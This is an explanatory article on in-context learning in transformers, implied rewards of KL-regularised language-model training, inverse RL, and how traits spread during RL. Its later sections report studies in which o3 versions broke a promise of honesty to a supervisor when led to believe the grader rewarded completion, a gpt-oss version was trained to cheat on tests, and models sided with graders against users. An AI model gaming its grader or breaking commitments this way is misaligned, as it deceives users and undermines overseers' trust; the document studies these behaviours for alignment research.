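A network can also take more steps by outputting intermediate results, as in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025). According to the summary of that work in *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025), a suitably trained layer produces a series of estimates for a linear regression problem, each about one gradient step better than the last.

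*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that training a single softmax attention layer on a classification task converges. The training targets came from a teacher that used plain gradient descent. The layer couldn't reproduce the teacher perfectly and converged to a step of normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient, so the learned algorithm provably differs from the one that generated its targets.

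### Reinforcement learning inside the network

Two papers from 2026 extend the analysis to reinforcement learning. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) used a linear attention layer that takes in part of an agent's experience and the weights that define the agent's Q-values, then outputs new weights. With the right parameters, the new weights are exactly those produced by an update of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the next action the agent actually takes.

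Liang and Lai proved that gradient flow converges to such parameters if it starts close enough to them and the training environments are varied enough. The training loss measures the distance from the correct SARSA update, so the network learns an algorithm that its designers already chose. In experiments, they trained the layer on 5,000 random MDPs with nine states and four actions. On 100 new MDPs, the layer's returns closely tracked SARSA's.

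Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, used softmax attention and no teacher. Their network estimates how much reward a fixed policy will collect starting from each state. They found weights that make each layer perform one round of temporal-difference learning, the update rule described in the first section. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding weights for linear attention.

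Xie and colleagues proved that their weights reduce a training loss to zero, its minimum, in the limit of long experience and many layers, provided that each state's attention falls mainly on itself. They didn't prove that training reaches these weights, but in experiments with three layers, the trained weights had the expected signs, positive for the reward and the next state's value and negative for the current state's value.

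These results identify an update rule rather than an objective. Temporal-difference learning treats its target as fixed, even though the target contains the network's own estimates. Its updates are therefore not, in general, the gradient of any single loss.

### Is an in-context loss a goal?

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that any flexible model trained by gradient descent could become a mesa-optimizer, including one that predicts the next word. But the one-layer network applies a fixed formula, without planning or comparing possible outputs, and the loss appears only in our explanation of why the formula works. The network therefore has no learned goal in the sense defined in the first section.

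Least squares also includes no preference about what happens in the world. If each prediction influenced the next element of the sequence, an agent that wanted accurate predictions would have a reason to steer the sequence towards zero, where prediction is trivial. The layer would still give the same output for the same input, because nothing in its formula represents the effects of its predictions.

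The case for calling the loss a goal would be stronger if the network had to reduce it to succeed. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tested this in layers designed to reduce an inner loss as they read their input. Taking more optimization steps on that loss lowered it but made the network worse at its task.

They then retrained networks from scratch with the inner update reversed, so that each step raised the loss. A language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.43 with the normal update to 16.19 with the reversed one, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.34% to 79.61%. Liu and colleagues explain that the other weights can compensate for the change of sign. In the scalar example, a reversed step gives Ŵ = −0.5, and a later weight of −1 restores the correct prediction. Armstrong and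 Mindermann did the same thing when they reversed both a planner and its reward. The experiment shows that a network can use the gradient of a loss even if the loss isn't low. Because engineers designed these layers, it doesn't show what happens when training produces an inner optimiser unprompted.

The reinforcement-learning networks come closer to having a goal, because their outputs can guide actions. In Liang and Lai's experiments, a separate rule usually picks the action with the highest Q-value under the weights the network returns. Past rewards therefore determine the next action, as they do for the recurrent network in the bandit problem. But the trained parameters don't favour any particular outcome. If the Q-values start at zero, reversing the sign of every reward in the recorded experience makes the same network return the opposite Q-values, and the rule picks the action it would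 otherwise have ranked last.

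## How much of this carries over to language models?

A full-size language model is far too complicated to solve the way Zheng and colleagues solved a single attention layer. But one exact result about rewards still applies, because it concerns only the probabilities of the model's responses, not how the network computes them.

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the prompt x plays the part of the state, and a whole response y can count as a single action. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. If π is the policy and π_ref the reference model, the training objective is the expected value of

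r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The expected log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

### From probabilities back to rewards

The best policy for this objective is the reference model "tilted" towards high rewards:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

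where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a classical result, which Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses as the starting point for a training method. To prove it, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The policy affects only the KL term, which is smallest when π equals π*.

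The rearranged formula recovers the reward from the two models' probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. It resembles the formula for Boltzmann-rational agents, but a single action has no later states, so shaping can only add that constant.

Suppose a model gives two answers to a question equally often before training, and afterwards gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. With β = 0.1, the log-ratios multiplied by β are 0.1 × log(0.8/0.5) = 0.047 and 0.1 × log(0.2/0.5) = −0.092. The reward for the first answer is higher by 0.139. The two rewards could be 0.139 and 0, or 1 and 0.861, but the gap is fixed.

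### What the formula needs

The calculation is right only under several conditions, and some of them often fail.

- Training must have reached the optimum. If the true gap were 1, the best policy at β = 0.1 would prefer the first answer by about 22,000 to 1. A run that stopped at 80/20 would still imply a gap of 0.139.
- The observer must know β to get the scale of the rewards right.
- The observer must know the reference model. If the model gave the first answer 90% of the time before training, the fall to 80% would imply that the first answer's reward is lower by 0.081.
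- The reference model must give every response some probability. If it never gives an answer, the best policy never gives it either, and the ratio is undefined.
- The network must be able to represent the tilted policy. Otherwise it settles on a compromise, and Zhang notes that different loss functions can lead to different compromises.

The reference model can also change during training. Zhang's method measures the penalty from the recent copy of the model that generated the data. If three exact updates of this kind took the model from 50/50 to 80/20, each with β = 0.1, the true gap would be only 0.046. Without a penalty (β = 0), the best policy gives only top-scoring responses, so its behavior doesn't indicate how the other responses compare.

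Whether the training method treats the response as a single action also matters. Zhang also analyses updates that tilt each token, roughly a word or part of a word, by its advantage under the policy that generated the data. Suppose half of all responses start with A and half with B. The only response that starts with B earns 0.5. Two equally likely responses start with A, and they earn 1 and 0. A and B have the same average reward, so the first update doesn't change their probabilities. At β = 0.1, however, the best policy for whole responses would start with A 99% of the time. Applying the whole-response formula after the token-by-token update would give a reward gap of 0.07 between the best response and the one that starts with B, when the true gap is 0.5.

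### Every policy has an implied reward

The formula gives an answer even when nobody trained the model on a reward. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) states that any fixed policy π is optimal for the reward β · log(π/π_ref), because tilting π_ref by this reward gives back π. This holds even for a model that learned its 80/20 split by copying examples, or one that a software bug damaged. It also holds for every positive β, so the policy doesn't determine the scale of its implied reward.

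The implied reward just restates the policy's probabilities on each prompt, in the same way that a dislike of going left restated the policy "always right". It can be 0.139 higher for the correct answer on one prompt and 0.139 higher for a wrong answer on the next.

The implied reward can also contain numbers that no feedback supports. Yamashita and colleagues use the log-ratio as a score while training a model to write programs. In their example, the first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The first is better than the third, but neither can be ranked against the second without deciding which tests matter most. Their training loss therefore leaves out the second program's score. The trained model still gives that program some probability, and therefore a definite implied reward, but this number comes from the starting model and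 from how the network generalises.

An experiment shows how far a trained model's implied reward can depart from the reward used to train it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of hints that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. They then tested the models on questions with wrong hints.

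A control model trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly when given no hints. When training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the models ended up ignoring the wrong test hints. But when training hints were right 50% of the time, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint, as did two of three runs at 75% and two of three at 90%. These models' log-ratios on those questions favoured the suggested answer, whereas the training reward favoured the correct one.

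These models had seen wrong hints in training, so if they had been perfectly optimised, they would not have followed them. Training probably stalled because copying a hint that is usually right scores higher at first than doing sums unreliably. If each model had been a table with a separate entry for every prompt, learning to follow correct hints would not have affected its answers to prompts with wrong ones.

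### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

An observer who can read both models' probabilities can calculate the log-ratio directly, but one who sees only text has to use IRL. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried IRL on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the models before this training, and looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher. This function was linear in features from the network's hidden layers.

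The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. This was slightly better than the classifier used as the original reward, so the method had found a similar but not identical function.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. On one benchmark, 5.6% of the smaller model's outputs were toxic before reinforcement learning, 4.2% after training on the original reward and 4.1% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 6.8%, 6.1% and 6.1%. When the original training had gone badly, the recovered reward for the smaller model did no better than chance, and training on it raised the share of toxic outputs to 8.8%.

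Joselowitz and colleagues also found the familiar ambiguity when they saved the reward function after each of 60 passes of IRL training. Eight of the 60 versions classified text about equally well but distributed their rewards differently. Some gave toxic text large penalties, while others gave non-toxic text large rewards. The researchers regard this as a strength, because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. But that choice reflects what the developer wants and adds no evidence about the model's goal.

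The experiment is also an easier test than an auditor would face. The researchers knew that the goal concerned toxicity and sorted the text into toxic and non-toxic before fitting a reward. If the model had also learned to prefer something unrelated to toxicity, comparing the two groups might not have revealed it, just as two questions about the coin failed to reveal a robot's preference for the lamp.

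### Changing beliefs about the grader

Developers usually train language models on scores that an automated grader gives their responses. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as a model whose goal is to get a high score. Their log-ratios are then identical too, so no analysis of those responses can tell the two goals apart.

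In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate them by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model on different synthetic documents written to look like ordinary text. In one experiment, the first copy's documents say that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents say the reverse. Both copies then get the same task, which they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest.

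A model that gives equal weight to the grader and the leadership should behave the same way in both conditions. If the first copy breaks its promise more often, the grader's supposed preference has more influence. Højmark and colleagues call this sensitivity reward-seeking. Unlike Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, theirs requires the model to represent its grader.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a model might not believe it or might recognise the prompt as a test. In one example, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

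They applied the method to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents made honesty more prominent regardless of what they said about the grader. The difference between the conditions is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

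They also used beliefs with no moral content, such as whether the grader prefers double quotation marks in code. The models' tendency to side with the grader against users or developers rose during training when averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three such features, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the effect changed comparatively little. This control makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later versions learned the documents better.

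A separate test used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and a version of it trained to cheat on tests for reward. On average, the original shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. Højmark and colleagues had not trained the cheating version themselves, so it was an outside check on the method.

These results support Christiano's side of the dispute about whether training produces agents that seek reward, at least for this training run. But they don't show why the models care about the grader. A model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being modified in a way that would interfere with another goal, and the measurement counts both as reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues consider reward-seeking to depend on the situation as well as the model, so a model that follows the grader in coding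 tasks may not do so in ordinary conversation. The o3 versions they tested had no safety training, so the percentages may not apply to models that have had it.

More varied training may not solve the problem. It helped the mice in mazes because some levels gave the cheese-seeker a higher score than the corner-seeker. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader gets full marks in every training situation, however varied the training is.

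### How an unrewarded trait can rise

A trait can also become more common in training even though training doesn't reward it directly and it isn't one of the model's goals. Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer, and training rewards only correctness. As in the earlier example, training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 80%.

| Answer | Before | Multiplied by | After |
|---|---|---|---|
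| Correct, with bullet points | 30% | 1.6 | 48% |
| Correct, without | 20% | 1.6 | 32% |
| Wrong, with bullet points | 20% | 0.4 | 8% |
| Wrong, without | 30% | 0.4 | 12% |

The share of answers with bullet points rises from 50% to 56% because bullet points were more common among the correct answers. If training continued until every answer was correct, the share would level off at 60%. Here, the log-ratios show that training did not reward bullet points themselves, since correct answers have the same implied reward with or without them. Someone who saw only the overall share might conclude that it did.

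Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They describe it with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for the evolution of biological traits. Let s measure how much of the trait a response has, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. The new average of s equals the old average of ω · s. Because ω averages 1, the change is

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s,

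where the covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability. In the table, the average of ω · s is 0.56 and the average of s is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.06. The equation has a second term for traits inside the network, because an update can change how a network represents the same response.

Soubki and colleagues first tested this on a policy stored as a table, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and some actions had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. They trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several actions for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation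 was negative, though training can't increase a trait that no action has.

In language models, the covariance has to be estimated from samples. In the experiment with hints, the sum of the estimates over training came within 0.016 of the measured change in how strongly wrong hints affected the answers. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model while it trained on word problems. They froze the layers up to the one where they measured the features, which makes the second term of the equation zero. The estimated and measured changes between successive updates had a correlation of 0.98. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within about five updates, but accuracy kept improving after that.

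The equation is true by definition for any update, so the close agreement shows only that sampled responses, about 2,000 for each update in the experiment with hints, are enough to estimate the covariance closely. As Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, the equation accounts for a change after it has happened and doesn't forecast the next one. Forecasting would require knowing how the network will change ω. They suggest that when an undesirable trait starts to spread, a penalty for it be subtracted from the reward, which requires someone to have thought of measuring that trait.

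### Forecasting which traits spread

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one attempt at a forecast. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of the sampled responses and its average advantage is A, each batch of GRPO training increases the behaviour's log-weight by

constant · p · A.

Beam's developers found that combining these two quantities predicted changes in behaviour more accurately than using only how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning. They estimated the constant from a single training run. In the bullet-point example, answers with bullet points are correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for all answers. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5, so answers with bullet points have an average advantage of 0.2. The formula therefore predicts that bullet points will become more common, even though the reward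 ignores them.

The same arithmetic suggests that more varied training could make reward-seeking worse. Suppose a habit that works in only one environment appears in half of the responses there, while reasoning about the grader appears in 1% of responses in every environment, and both have the same average advantage. If training covers 10 environments equally, the habit appears in 5% of all responses and is reinforced five times as fast as reasoning about the grader. With 100 environments, the habit appears in only 0.5% of responses, and reasoning about the grader is reinforced twice as fast. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. For real models this is a hypothesis, though the rise in grader-following during o3's training is consistent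 with it.

The starting point also matters. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first, and early success makes those strategies more common. Similarly, in the three-action example of Mei and colleagues, a common but second-best action gained probability faster than the best one.

Researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research are trying to make such arguments measurable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that expresses the pressures behind a trait's rise or fall as separate quantities. The researchers checked it in several reinforcement-learning set-ups. They want to identify which pressure makes a misaligned trait more common, so that developers can change that part of training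 instead of penalising the trait after it appears.
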